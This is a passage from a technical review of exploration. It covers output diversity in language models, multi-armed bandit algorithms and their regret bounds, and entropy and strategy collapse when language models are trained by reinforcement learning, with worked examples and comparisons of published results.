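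The extra variety can be useful for training other models. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 mathematics problems with each type of prompt, then fine-tuned three smaller models on the problems, with solutions from another model. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 32.8% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on problems from direct requests lowered it to 30.6%, while problems from lists raised it to 34.3% and problems from basic verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1%.

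They also tested when variety disappears, using Tülu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model with a saved checkpoint after each stage of broad post-training. The base model's semantic diversity on poems was 45.4%. With direct requests, diversity fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, while verbalized sampling kept it at around 30% throughout. So even after preference training, users could still get a good part of the base model's variety by prompting differently. But more than two-thirds of the drop with direct requests came before the model saw any preference data, so typicality bias in raters' judgments cannot explain most of the loss.

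## What exploration means in bandit theory and reinforcement learning

Exploration means choosing an action partly to learn from the result. Answers sampled from a language model can therefore show how varied its output is, but not whether it is exploring. Variety and exploration often occur together, because a learner that tries unfamiliar options makes varied choices, but each can occur without the other, even in a problem with only two options.

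### Bandits and regret

The multi-armed bandit problem takes its name from "one-armed bandit," a slang term for a slot machine. *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (Lai and Robbins, 1985) describes an imaginary machine with several arms, each of which pays random rewards from its own unknown distribution. The player pulls one arm per round and tries to win as much as possible over many rounds. Lai and Robbins call clinical trials "a more worthy setting" for the problem, where the arms are treatments of unknown effectiveness and each round is a new patient.

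In a bandit problem, the player sees only the payout of the arm they pull, so an algorithm that always chooses the first arm can't learn whether the second is better (Slivkins, 2019, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*). By contrast, an investor can see how every stock performs without buying any.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) contrasts the bandit problem with passive learning, in which the learner is given data and only has to generalise from it. Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset is passive in this sense, because the model's answers do not affect the data it learns from. When a model is trained on rewards, its answers determine which rewards it receives, so the learning problem also includes exploration.

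If μ* is the average payout of the best arm and μ(a) is the average payout of arm a, the learner's regret, or lost reward, after T rounds is

R(T) = μ*T − Σ μ(aₜ)

where aₜ is the arm chosen in round t. The formula uses each arm's true average, so a good choice with an unlucky result adds no regret.

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4, and both give 0 otherwise. Each pull of B adds 0.2 to the regret, and each pull of A adds nothing. If regret grows in proportion to time, the learner keeps choosing B at a constant rate, whereas if regret grows with the logarithm of time, the learner chooses B less and less often.

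### How a greedy learner gets stuck

A greedy learner always pulls the arm with the highest average payout so far. Suppose it first tries each arm once and breaks ties at random.

| First result from A | First result from B | Probability | What the greedy learner does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | Fails | 0.36 | Pulls A forever |
| Fails | Pays | 0.16 | Pulls B forever |
| Pays | Pays | 0.24 | Breaks the tie and may settle on either arm |
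| Fails | Fails | 0.24 | Breaks the tie and may settle on either arm |

If A's first pull fails and B's succeeds, A's average is 0. B's average will fall towards 0.4 but never reach 0, because B has already succeeded once. The learner therefore never pulls A again, and its estimate of A remains based on a single pull even as its estimate of B becomes very accurate.

This case alone adds 0.16 × 0.2, or 0.032, to the expected regret in every later round. The total is at least 32 after 1,000 rounds and 3,200 after 100,000. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), which tests language models on bandit problems, calls a run a "suffix failure" if the learner never chooses the best arm after some point.

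### Epsilon-greedy

The simplest remedy is to make some choices at random. In each round, an epsilon-greedy learner pulls a random arm with probability ε and otherwise pulls the arm with the highest average payout. It will eventually return to A and find that A pays more often than B.

If ε stays constant, the learner keeps choosing at random long after it has enough data. With ε at 0.1, it pulls B in at least 5% of rounds, which adds an average of at least 0.01 to regret per round. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, point out that a constant ε therefore leads to linear regret. They prove that regret is logarithmic if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of the round. Regret grows more slowly in this case because the number of random pulls grows in proportion to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, which grows like the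 logarithm of n.

The schedule has to fit the problem. Auer and colleagues set ε in round n to cK/(d²n), where K is the number of arms, c is a constant and d is a number no larger than the gap between the best arm and the next best. For A and B, with d at 0.2 and c at about 5, the learner would choose entirely at random for roughly the first 250 rounds. At round 1,000, it would still choose at random a quarter of the time.

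A learner rarely knows the gap in advance. Slivkins gives a schedule that works without it, in which ε shrinks more slowly, roughly as the cube root of 1/n. But regret then grows roughly as n to the power of two-thirds, much faster than logarithmically. Slivkins calls this exploration non-adaptive because the schedule ignores the rewards, so with more than two arms, a random pull is as likely to land on an arm that has failed a hundred times as on one that might be the best.

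### Upper confidence bounds

An upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm takes account of how much data the learner has on each arm. Lai and Robbins used upper confidence bounds in their 1985 paper, and Auer and colleagues later introduced a simpler version, UCB1. It pulls each arm once, then gives every arm an index:

index = average payout + √(2 ln n / nⱼ)

Here n is the total number of pulls so far and nⱼ is the number of pulls of arm j. In each round, the learner pulls the arm with the highest index.

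The square root is a margin of error. For an arm with a given number of pulls, a standard bound on the error of a sample average shows that the chance of the arm's true average exceeding its index is at most 1/n⁴. The margin shrinks as the learner pulls the arm and slowly grows as it pulls others.

Suppose A fails on its first pull, and B pays on its first pull but fails on the next two.

| Pulls so far | A's average (pulls) | B's average (pulls) | A's index | B's index | Next pull |
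|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (1) | 1 (1) | 1.18 | 2.18 | B |
| 3 | 0 (1) | 0.50 (2) | 1.48 | 1.55 | B |
| 4 | 0 (1) | 0.33 (3) | 1.67 | 1.29 | A |

A greedy learner would still choose B after four pulls, because B's average reward of 0.33 is higher than A's 0. UCB1 returns to A because one failure is weak evidence against it. Even if every pull of B had succeeded, UCB1 would have returned to A after B's fifth pull, with indices of 1.89 for A and 1.85 for B.

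Slivkins notes that an arm's index can be high because the arm has given high rewards or because the learner has rarely tried it, and both are good reasons to pull it. If the arm is good, it will keep giving high rewards, and if not, its index will fall after more pulls. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, call this approach to choosing arms the optimism principle.

Once the learner has pulled B more than 8 ln n / 0.2² times, the margin on B is less than half the gap between the arms. UCB1 can then choose B only if one of its estimates is unusually far from the truth. From this, Auer and colleagues prove that the expected regret for A and B is at most 40 ln n + 0.86. This bound is loose in the short run. After 1,000 rounds it is 277, although a learner that pulled B every time would have a regret of only 200. After 100,000 rounds it is 461, out of a possible 20,000.

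Auer and colleagues also compared their methods on seven sets of arms, with 100,000 pulls per run. Epsilon-greedy with a shrinking ε almost always did best when they tuned it for the particular set, and a modified version of UCB1 usually came close. But epsilon-greedy quickly got worse when it was poorly tuned, and it did less well when there were several inferior arms with different payouts. Upper confidence bounds had the practical advantage of needing little tuning in these tests.

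### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, uses probability instead of optimism. As *Can large language models explore in-context?* describes it, the learner treats each arm's average payout as a draw from a known distribution, the prior. After each pull, it combines the prior with the results so far to get a posterior, an updated distribution over the possible averages. In each round, it draws one value for each arm from the posterior and pulls the arm with the highest draw.

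With a uniform prior, every payout probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start. After s payouts and f failures, the posterior density at p is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ. In the state where A has failed once and B has paid once in three pulls, the posteriors are

A: 2(1 − p), B: 12p(1 − p)²

The chance that A's draw exceeds a given value b is (1 − b)². Averaging this over B's posterior gives

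∫ 12b(1 − b)⁴ db = 0.40

so the learner returns to A with probability 0.40. When B had paid on its only pull, the probability was 0.17, and after B's first failure it was 0.30.

In this example, the posterior averages are 0.33 for A and 0.40 for B, so by the learner's own estimate, exploring A gives up 0.07 of expected payout in the next round. If only one round remained, B would be the right choice. With a thousand rounds left, it makes sense to pull A, because wrongly abandoning it would lose 0.2 of expected payout in each of them.

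Random choices of B become rarer as data accumulate. If A had paid 60 times in 100 pulls and B 40 times in 100, Thompson sampling would choose B only about 0.2% of the time. The learner needs no schedule for this, because the posteriors overlap less as they narrow.

Slivkins proves that the posterior depends only on the record of pulls and rewards, not on which algorithm chose the arms or in what order. The same data are therefore equally informative whether they come from random pulls or a careful learner, but the careful learner usually gives up less reward to collect them.

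### The lower limit on regret

Even a good learner has to keep checking inferior arms occasionally. Lai and Robbins proved that, for any learner that does reasonably well on every problem of a given kind, expected regret eventually grows at least as fast as

Σ (μ* − μⱼ) / KL(μⱼ‖μ*) × ln n

where the sum runs over the inferior arms and the KL divergence compares the arm's payouts with those of the best arm. "Reasonably well" means that regret grows more slowly than any power of n, however small. The condition excludes learners such as one that always pulls A, which has no regret here but would lose badly if B were the better arm.

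For two arms that either pay 1 or fail, the divergence is

KL(0.4‖0.6) = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.081

The minimum regret is therefore about 0.2/0.081 × ln n, or 2.47 ln n. This means the learner has to choose B about 12.3 ln n times, which is 142 times in the first 100,000 rounds.

The KL divergence appears because the learner has to rule out the possibility that B is slightly better than A, with a payout probability just above 0.6. Each pull of B provides, on average, 0.081 nats of evidence against that possibility, and the learner needs about ln n nats in total. If it abandoned B with less evidence, it would sometimes do so when B was the better arm, and the loss would continue for all the remaining rounds.

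The table compares this rate with the other results for A and B.

| Rounds | Random choice | Greedy, at least | Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.1), at least | UCB1, at most | Lai–Robbins rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 32 | 10 | 277 | 17 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 3,200 | 1,000 | 461 | 28 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 320,000 | 100,000 | 646 | 40 |

The Lai–Robbins rate applies in the long run, so 17 is not a strict minimum for the first 1,000 rounds. UCB1's guarantee grows at the same logarithmic rate but is about 16 times as large. Slivkins notes that a version of Thompson sampling comes arbitrarily close to the Lai–Robbins constant.

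Regret can be higher when the arms are very similar. Slivkins shows that, for any learner and any fixed number of rounds T, there is a set of K arms for which regret is at least on the order of √(KT). In the hardest cases, the best arm is better by only about √(K/T), which is too little to detect reliably in T rounds. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, the gap is about 0.014.

### Randomness, entropy bonuses and directed exploration

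Random choice, entropy bonuses and directed exploration all lead a learner to try more than one option, but in different ways. Random choice ignores the rewards. An entropy bonus rewards the learner for spreading probability over the options, so the learner maximises its expected reward plus β times the entropy of its policy. Directed exploration favours actions whose value is uncertain in a way that more data would reduce.

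The entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference model, so the optimal policy gives each arm a probability proportional to exp(average reward/β), regardless of how many pulls the average is based on.

The table gives the probability that the next pull is of the arm with an average of 0, both in the state after four pulls and in a state where two other arms have the same averages but a hundred times as much data.

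| Rule | 0 payouts in 1 pull, against 1 in 3 | 0 payouts in 100 pulls, against 100 in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 50% |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Entropy bonus, β = 0.1 | 3% | 3% |
| UCB1 | 100% | 0% |
| Thompson sampling | 40% | Almost 0% |

An arm may well be the better one after one failure, but almost certainly is not after a hundred. Only UCB1 and Thompson sampling treat these cases differently.

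An entropy bonus also keeps reducing the learner's reward if β stays constant. Suppose a learner knows that A gives a reward of 0.6 and B gives 0.4. With a β of 0.1, its policy would still choose B 12% of the time, even though it has nothing left to learn, and this would reduce its reward by 0.024 per round on average.

A policy that chooses between A and B at random forever has an entropy of 0.69 nats, the maximum for two options. It loses 0.1 per round, so its regret is linear. In the long run it does worse than the greedy learner, which settles on A more than half the time. UCB1's next choice is determined by the results so far, except when there is a tie, so the choice has zero entropy, but UCB1's regret is only logarithmic.

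Exploration can also follow a fixed schedule, which is neither random nor directed. Lai and Robbins describe an earlier rule by Robbins that reserves certain rounds for each arm in advance and is greedy in the others. For example, the learner could pull A in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and B in rounds 2, 5, 10, 17, and so on. These pulls are frequent enough to correct any early mistake, and rare enough that the average reward per round approaches that of the best arm. But the reserved pulls of B alone reduce the total reward by about 200 over a million rounds, because the rule keeps testing B on the same schedule however strong the evidence against it becomes.

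The entropy of a single choice differs from the variety in a learner's record of choices. UCB1's first few rounds look varied because they contain both arms, even though no choice was random. Later, its choices are nearly all the same because it has found the better arm. A learner that pulled B 142 times in 100,000 rounds would have a record entropy of only about 0.01 nats. A fall in variety during learning can therefore mean that exploration succeeded or that it never happened, as with a greedy learner stuck on B.

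Regret is also only one way to judge exploration. Slivkins describes a version of the problem in which the learner's only goal is to name the best arm at the end, and losses along the way do not count. Alternating between the arms then works very well. After 100 pulls each of A and B, the chance that B's average is at least as high as A's is about 0.3%. Undirected variety can therefore be very useful if something later compares the results and acts on them.

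Sampling repeatedly from a language model in separate calls resembles following a policy that always chooses at random, because no result affects the next choice. The model can explore in the bandit sense only if it receives the results through further training or its prompt.

### Deep exploration

In a bandit problem, the learner faces the same situation after every pull, but in reinforcement learning more generally, an action changes the situation and therefore what the learner can find out next.

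Suppose a learner at one end of a corridor must choose up to 20 times between stepping forward and turning back, which ends the attempt. Each step forward carries a penalty of 0.01, and the last step also earns a prize of 1. A greedy learner that has never seen the prize accounts only for the penalty, so it turns back at once. A learner that chooses at random has maximum entropy at every step, but it reaches the prize only once in 1,048,576 attempts on average. With 30 steps, it would succeed about once in a billion attempts.

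Epsilon-greedy does even worse before it finds the prize. If the learner prefers to turn back and ε is 0.1, it steps forward with probability 0.05 each time. The chance of 20 forward steps in a row is about one in 10²⁶.

Considering only the uncertainty about the next reward is not enough either, because the learner soon knows the exact penalty for one step. The reason to take the first step is what the learner might discover 19 steps later. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, argue that reliably efficient reinforcement learning requires this kind of planning, which they call deep exploration.

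Osband and colleagues extend Thompson sampling from single payouts to value functions, which estimate the total future reward from taking each action in each situation. Before each attempt, the learner draws one plausible value function, then always chooses the action with the highest value under that function until the attempt ends. If the value of an action is very uncertain, the draws vary widely, and some will be high enough for the learner to try it. The exact posterior over value functions is usually too hard to compute, so they aim to sample from an approximation.

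In the corridor, some draws will put a high value on the unexplored far end. If one draw in ten is high enough to make the walk worthwhile, the learner will go the whole way about once in ten attempts, provided it keeps the same draw throughout. If it made a new draw before every step, it would need 20 favourable draws in a row, which has a probability of one in 10²⁰.

### When greedy choice is enough

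Exploration can do harm. In medicine, for example, it can mean giving a patient the treatment that currently looks worse. This is one reason researchers have looked for conditions under which a learner can do without it. Most of the results concern contextual bandits, in which the learner sees some information before each choice, such as a patient's age and medical history, and has to learn which arm is best in each context.

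Suppose treatment A works better for young patients and treatment B for old ones. A greedy doctor who has had bad luck with A may underrate it but still prefer it for the very youngest patients. Those patients' results then correct the doctor's estimate, and the doctor starts giving A to slightly older patients too. If all patients were the same, a doctor who underrated A would never use it again, like the greedy learner stuck on B.

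Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, prove that greedy choice is sufficient for two arms when the contexts vary enough, a condition they call covariate diversity. When this condition holds, standard algorithms may explore more than necessary. Since a learner may not know whether it holds, they also propose Greedy-First, which uses the contexts and rewards seen so far to decide whether to stay greedy or start exploring. In their simulations, Greedy-First explored less than Thompson sampling and upper confidence bound methods and performed better.

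*A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit Problem* (2018) examines how much contexts must vary for greedy choice to work well. It assumes that the average reward is a linear function of the context. An adversary chooses the contexts to make the learner fail, and random noise with a standard deviation of σ then alters them slightly. Greedy choice has no useful worst-case guarantee without this noise, but adding it makes average regret per round shrink towards zero. The guarantee weakens as σ gets smaller.

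The result also depends on whether the arms share one reward function. If they do, pulling any arm gives the learner information about all of them. If each arm has its own function, the learner gets none about an arm it has stopped choosing, so it may need data on every arm before it starts. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) proves a tighter limit on greedy regret than the 2018 analysis, but one extension requires substantial initial data. *Structured Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) generalises the analysis further, and its guarantee allows an initial period of linear regret.

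In all these cases, the greedy learner tries other arms, and so learns about them, only because the contexts change. With the same context and the same data, it would choose the same arm every time.

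## Exploration while a language model is trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the rewards for a language model's answers change what it samples next. Separate calls to a model lack this feedback. Training can reinforce only answers that the model samples, so losing variety early limits what it can learn later.

### One update, and why lost variety is hard to regain

The GRPO algorithm samples a group of answers to each problem, often 8 or 16, and turns each answer's reward r into an advantage:

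A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative advantage. If 4 of the 16 answers in a group are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. Groups in which every answer is correct, or every answer is wrong, give no signal, so Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) discard them in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*.

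Suppose the model uses a method on 1% of its attempts at a problem. The chance that the method is absent from a group of 16 attempts is 0.99¹⁶, or 85%. If the model uses the method on only 0.1% of attempts, the chance is 98%. If no other method works, all 16 answers in those groups are wrong and the model learns nothing from the problem.

A rare method that works can lose probability without ever failing if a more common method also works. Suppose the common method has a probability of 0.80, the rare one 0.01 and wrong answers 0.19. Suppose also that a group of 16 answers contains 13 that use the common method and three that are wrong. In a simplified model with one logit per kind of answer and a step size of 1, the update raises the common method to 0.895 and lowers wrong answers to 0.097. The rare method falls to 0.0076, although its own logit has not changed. Once the model is right 99%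 of the time, 85% of its groups contain only correct answers, which leaves few updates that could bring the rare method back.

Methods like this can also settle on the wrong arm in an ordinary bandit problem. Suppose arm A always pays 1, arm B always pays 0.5, and the learner starts with equal probabilities. After each pull, it raises that arm's logit by the reward divided by the arm's probability, a simple version of natural policy gradient. If the first three pulls are all B, the probability of B rises to 0.73, then 0.84, then 0.91. About 24% of learners starting from equal probabilities never pull A. A's probability never reaches zero, but repeated pulls of B shrink it so quickly that the learner isn't guaranteed to ever pull A.

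*Beyond Variance Reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) proved that the result of training can depend on the baseline, the number subtracted from each reward. In one bandit problem with three arms, the baseline that makes the updates least noisy can lead the learner to a poor arm, while one that makes them noisier always leads to the best arm. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) found that when an algorithm learns from its own samples, there is a trade-off between learning quickly and being certain to reach the best arm eventually.

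These results are only an analogy for language models, because developers rarely train them with natural policy gradient. GRPO uses the group's average reward as its baseline, so if every pull in a group were B, the advantages would all be zero and the update would neither raise the probability of B further nor restore the probability of A.

### The decline in entropy

To measure how quickly variety disappears, Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on narrow sets of mathematics or programming problems, with no KL penalty, and tracked the average entropy per token. Over 2,400 updates, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200. Entropy then continued towards zero while accuracy levelled off.

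Two fitted constants, a and b, were enough to describe the relation between accuracy R and entropy H in each run:

R = −a exp(H) + b

Cui and colleagues modelled accuracy during training as b − a·exp(H), where H is the model's entropy and a and b are fitted constants. Accuracy therefore rises as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of b − a at zero entropy. If a were 0.1 and b were 0.5, accuracy would be 23% at an entropy of 1, 34% at 0.5 and 40% at zero. For the Qwen2.5 models, they fitted the constants to the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three algorithms gave the same curve, which suggests that the constants depend on the model and the data.

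The fit does not show that more entropy would raise accuracy, because both quantities change as training proceeds. When Cui and colleagues changed the entropy directly, they saw no relation between its level and the model's performance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to studies in which deliberately reducing entropy improved results. There is still reason to expect learning to slow as entropy falls. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) proves that, for a softmax policy, the size of the policy gradient is at most twice the entropy, so at an entropy of 0.01 the gradient can be no larger than 0.02. This limit applies whether the model has found the best answers or is stuck on poor ones.

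### Why entropy falls

Cui and colleagues also derived a formula for the change in entropy after one small update:

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln π(a), π(a) A(a))

Here η is the learning rate, π(a) is the probability of action a, and A(a) is its advantage. The covariance is positive when training reinforces the actions that are already probable. The derivation assumes a separate logit for every action in every situation, but a real model computes all its logits from the same weights.

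The table shows the formula applied to a problem with three possible answers, which have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A different answer is correct in each row. The advantage here is the reward minus the average reward, and the learning rate is 0.1.

| Probability of the correct answer | Covariance | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.099 | −0.010 |
| 0.2 | −0.066 | +0.007 |
| 0.1 | −0.032 | +0.003 |

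Entropy falls when the model favours the correct answer and rises when the correct answer is unlikely. In the experiments, the covariance stayed positive throughout training and was higher for easier problems. A base model that is fairly good at a task therefore loses entropy as it improves. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) later compared the formula's predictions with the changes in entropy between saved checkpoints. The predicted direction was right in 42 of 44 cases, and the median error in the size of the change was 12.7%.

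A few tokens account for much of the effect. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance averaged 0.003 across all tokens but 5.65 among the top 0.02%.

### Pass@k

Accuracy on one attempt cannot show whether a model has lost alternative ways to solve a problem. Researchers therefore also use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For example, a model that always solves 60% of the problems in a test and never solves the rest is more accurate on one attempt than a model that solves every problem on 30% of its attempts, but the second model has a higher pass@k when k is large.

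| Attempts | Always solves 60% of problems | Solves every problem 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 2 | 60% | 51% |
| 3 | 60% | 65.7% |
| 16 | 60% | 99.7% |

The first model is better for someone who will read one answer, but it can learn nothing more from GRPO on these problems because each of its groups of answers is either entirely correct or entirely wrong. The second model produces both correct and wrong answers in 99.7% of its groups of 16, so it can learn from almost every problem.

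### Does training on rewards widen what a model can do?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to test whether RLVR gives models new abilities. For mathematics, they compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained narrowly on mathematics. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

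The same pattern appeared in programming and in questions about images, although the starting models for those tests had already been through general fine-tuning. In a separate mathematics run, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily.

A model can reach the right final answer by faulty reasoning, and this is more likely to happen at least once over hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. Lucky guesses do not explain the base model's wider coverage in that sample.

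They also raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This improved its pass@k slightly, but the base model remained ahead. The missing solutions had apparently become too unlikely for a higher temperature to recover. Sampling 32 answers per problem in training instead of 8 helped a little. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower, even though the penalty should keep a model closer to its starting point.

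Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current RLVR can achieve. The evidence for narrower coverage is good, but the evidence that every solution was already present in the base model is weaker. It includes a comparison of the probabilities the base model assigned to the trained model's answers, which covered only two problems. A finite number of samples also cannot distinguish a method that has disappeared from one that has become rare, since a method with a probability of 0.1% has a 77% chance of not appearing in 256 attempts. The difference matters little during training, when the model usually gets far fewer attempts at each problem.

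In *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, Dang and colleagues had already observed that pass@k fell after RLVR as well as during supervised fine-tuning. Yue and colleagues describe that analysis as limited in scope and say it did not examine how the trained model relates to its base model.

Other researchers reject the idea of a fixed limit. Cui and colleagues accept that there is a ceiling when entropy runs out, but they attribute it to the loss of entropy rather than to reinforcement learning (RL) itself. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a broad mixture of tasks. They used a KL penalty and periodically replaced its reference model with a newer copy. The trained model had a higher pass@k than the starting model in many tests, including on some tasks that the starting model never solved. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning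 Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can take a model beyond its base, using a planned sequence of training problems called a curriculum.

The two sides may be describing different kinds of training. In their own runs, Yue and colleagues trained on 2,000 mathematics problems, and repeated practice on a set that small leaves more and more groups with answers that are all correct or all wrong. New kinds of task, or problems at the right difficulty, produce groups with both correct and wrong answers. Longer training alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because pass@256 fell as Yue and colleagues trained for longer.

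Yu and colleagues' results are less clear-cut. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on 8,000 mathematics problems with each of six algorithms and measured pass@64 on a test of 500 problems. At 3 billion parameters, four of the six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model's 92.8%, including the one trained with GRPO, which scored 93.0%, or one problem more. At 7 billion parameters, none scored higher, and only one equalled the base model's 94.8%. They ran each algorithm once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

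### Which entropy matters

Like the diversity scores for the Olmo 3 models, total entropy mixes correct answers with mistakes. Yu and colleagues separate the two with an exact formula:

H(Y) = H(R) + p₊ H(Y | correct) + p₋ H(Y | wrong)

Y is the whole answer, and R indicates whether it is correct. The model gives a correct answer with probability p₊ and a wrong one with probability p₋. H(R) is the uncertainty about whether the model will answer correctly.

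Suppose again that a model gives two correct answers with probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02, and 90 different wrong answers with a probability of 0.01 each. The table compares this model with two models that training could produce. Both trained models are right 99% of the time, but one keeps the two correct answers in their original proportions and the other keeps only one of them.

| Source of entropy (nats) | Before training | Both correct answers kept | One correct answer kept |
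|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.325 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Among correct answers | 0.050 | 0.495 | 0 |
| Among wrong answers | 4.050 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Total | 4.425 | 0.596 | 0.101 |

Eliminating mistakes lowers the total by 3.83 nats without removing a correct answer. Losing the rarer correct answer lowers it by only another 0.50.

Yu and colleagues found that entropy per token in their trained models was higher in wrong answers than in correct ones for all 12 combinations of model size and algorithm. The difference remained when they compared answers to the same questions, though two of the 12 results were statistically uncertain. Entropy did not predict which algorithm would produce the most accurate model. With the GTPO algorithm, entropy fell close to zero by a quarter of the way through training. When always choosing the most probable token, the 7-billion-parameter model trained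 with GTPO still solved 71% of the test problems, compared with 71.8% for the model trained with GRPO.

The researchers also grouped sound solutions by mathematical strategy and calculated the effective number of strategies. The trained models kept between 84% and nearly 100% of the starting number. At both sizes, models that kept more strategies tended to have a higher pass@64, and at 7 billion parameters, ranking the models by either measure gave the same order. This is weak evidence that the variety of strategies matters more than total entropy, since there were only six models at one size and five at the other, and the researchers call the result exploratory.

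Where entropy occurs within an answer may also matter. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* reports that training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, where a line of reasoning can branch, worked as well as training on all tokens. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the same method scored 7.7 and 11.0 points higher than training on all tokens on two sets of competition problems. Training only on the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy made performance much worse.

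### Strategy collapse

Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that a model's loss of strategies during training can eventually cause its accuracy to collapse. In their experiments with models from the Qwen and Phi families, accuracy rose for a while under several common training methods and then dropped abruptly. Adding a KL penalty did not reliably prevent the drop.

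One way to define a strategy is by how answers affect each other in training. Two answers belong to the same strategy if reinforcing one also reinforces the other, and if both respond in nearly the same way to updates from all the other answers examined. When another language model sorted correct solutions by method, pairs that used the same method were much more strongly linked in this sense than pairs that used different methods.

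Their main theorem states that, after an initial period, training will with high probability put nearly all of a problem's probability on one strategy. It depends on several assumptions:

- The training and test problems are large independent samples from the same distribution.
- The model collects new answers after every update.
- Accuracy stays above 0% and below 100% throughout the period.
- The learning rate η, the clipping limit ε and the answer length L in tokens satisfy η ≪ ε < 1 ≪ L ≪ 1/η ≪ L³.

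A learning rate of one in a million and answers of 2,000 tokens fit the last condition, since 2,000 is far below a million, which is far below eight billion. The proof also treats several quantities, such as the advantages, as nearly constant while the strategies compete. It relies on a result that two strategies almost never benefit equally from training, so one benefits more even if both lead to correct answers.

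A second theorem gives the minimum number of usable strategies a model needs to reach a given accuracy across a whole test. It assumes that a strategy for one problem rarely produces the answer to another. Huang and colleagues combine the two results to conclude that training keeps reducing the number of strategies until the model has too few to sustain its accuracy. They name GPQA, a set of science questions, as an exception because each question has only four options, so a strategy can easily give the right letter for many questions.

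This may explain the abrupt drops, but concentration does not always end in failure. A model could keep one good method for each problem and remain accurate, like the model that always solves 60% of problems. The second theorem gives the minimum only up to an unspecified constant, so it cannot be used to predict when such a model would fail. GTPO's models stayed accurate with almost no entropy, and Cui and colleagues' models levelled off instead of collapsing.

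### Remedies that keep or add randomness

Researchers have proposed many ways to keep a model exploring during training. Most affect how random the model's choices are, while fewer direct it towards something it has yet to learn.

| Remedy | What it does | Directed exploration? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher upper clipping limit | Lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster | No |
| Covariance control | Slows the updates that reduce entropy most | No |
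| Entropy bonus or floor | Keeps probability spread out | No |
| Novelty bonus | Rewards answers the model has rarely tried | Partly |
| Varied strategy prompts | Makes the model try several named methods | Partly |
| Evolution strategies | Tries small random changes to the model | Not usually |

Clipping limits how far a batch of answers can move a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops gaining at 0.012, while one with a probability of 0.80 can reach 0.96. The upper limit therefore restricts unlikely tokens most. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower one reduced it. Well-chosen limits can prevent entropy from collapsing without an added penalty or bonus.

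Cui and colleagues instead target the tokens with the highest covariance. Their Clip-Cov method randomly picks 0.02% of all tokens from those with high covariance and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the 0.02% or 0.2% of tokens with the highest covariance. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics tests after narrow training on mathematics.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
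|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a higher upper limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

The researchers claim improvements on every test, but Clip-Cov scored below GRPO on one of the seven at both model sizes. They did not use pass@k on these tests, so the scores do not show whether the models could solve a wider range of problems.

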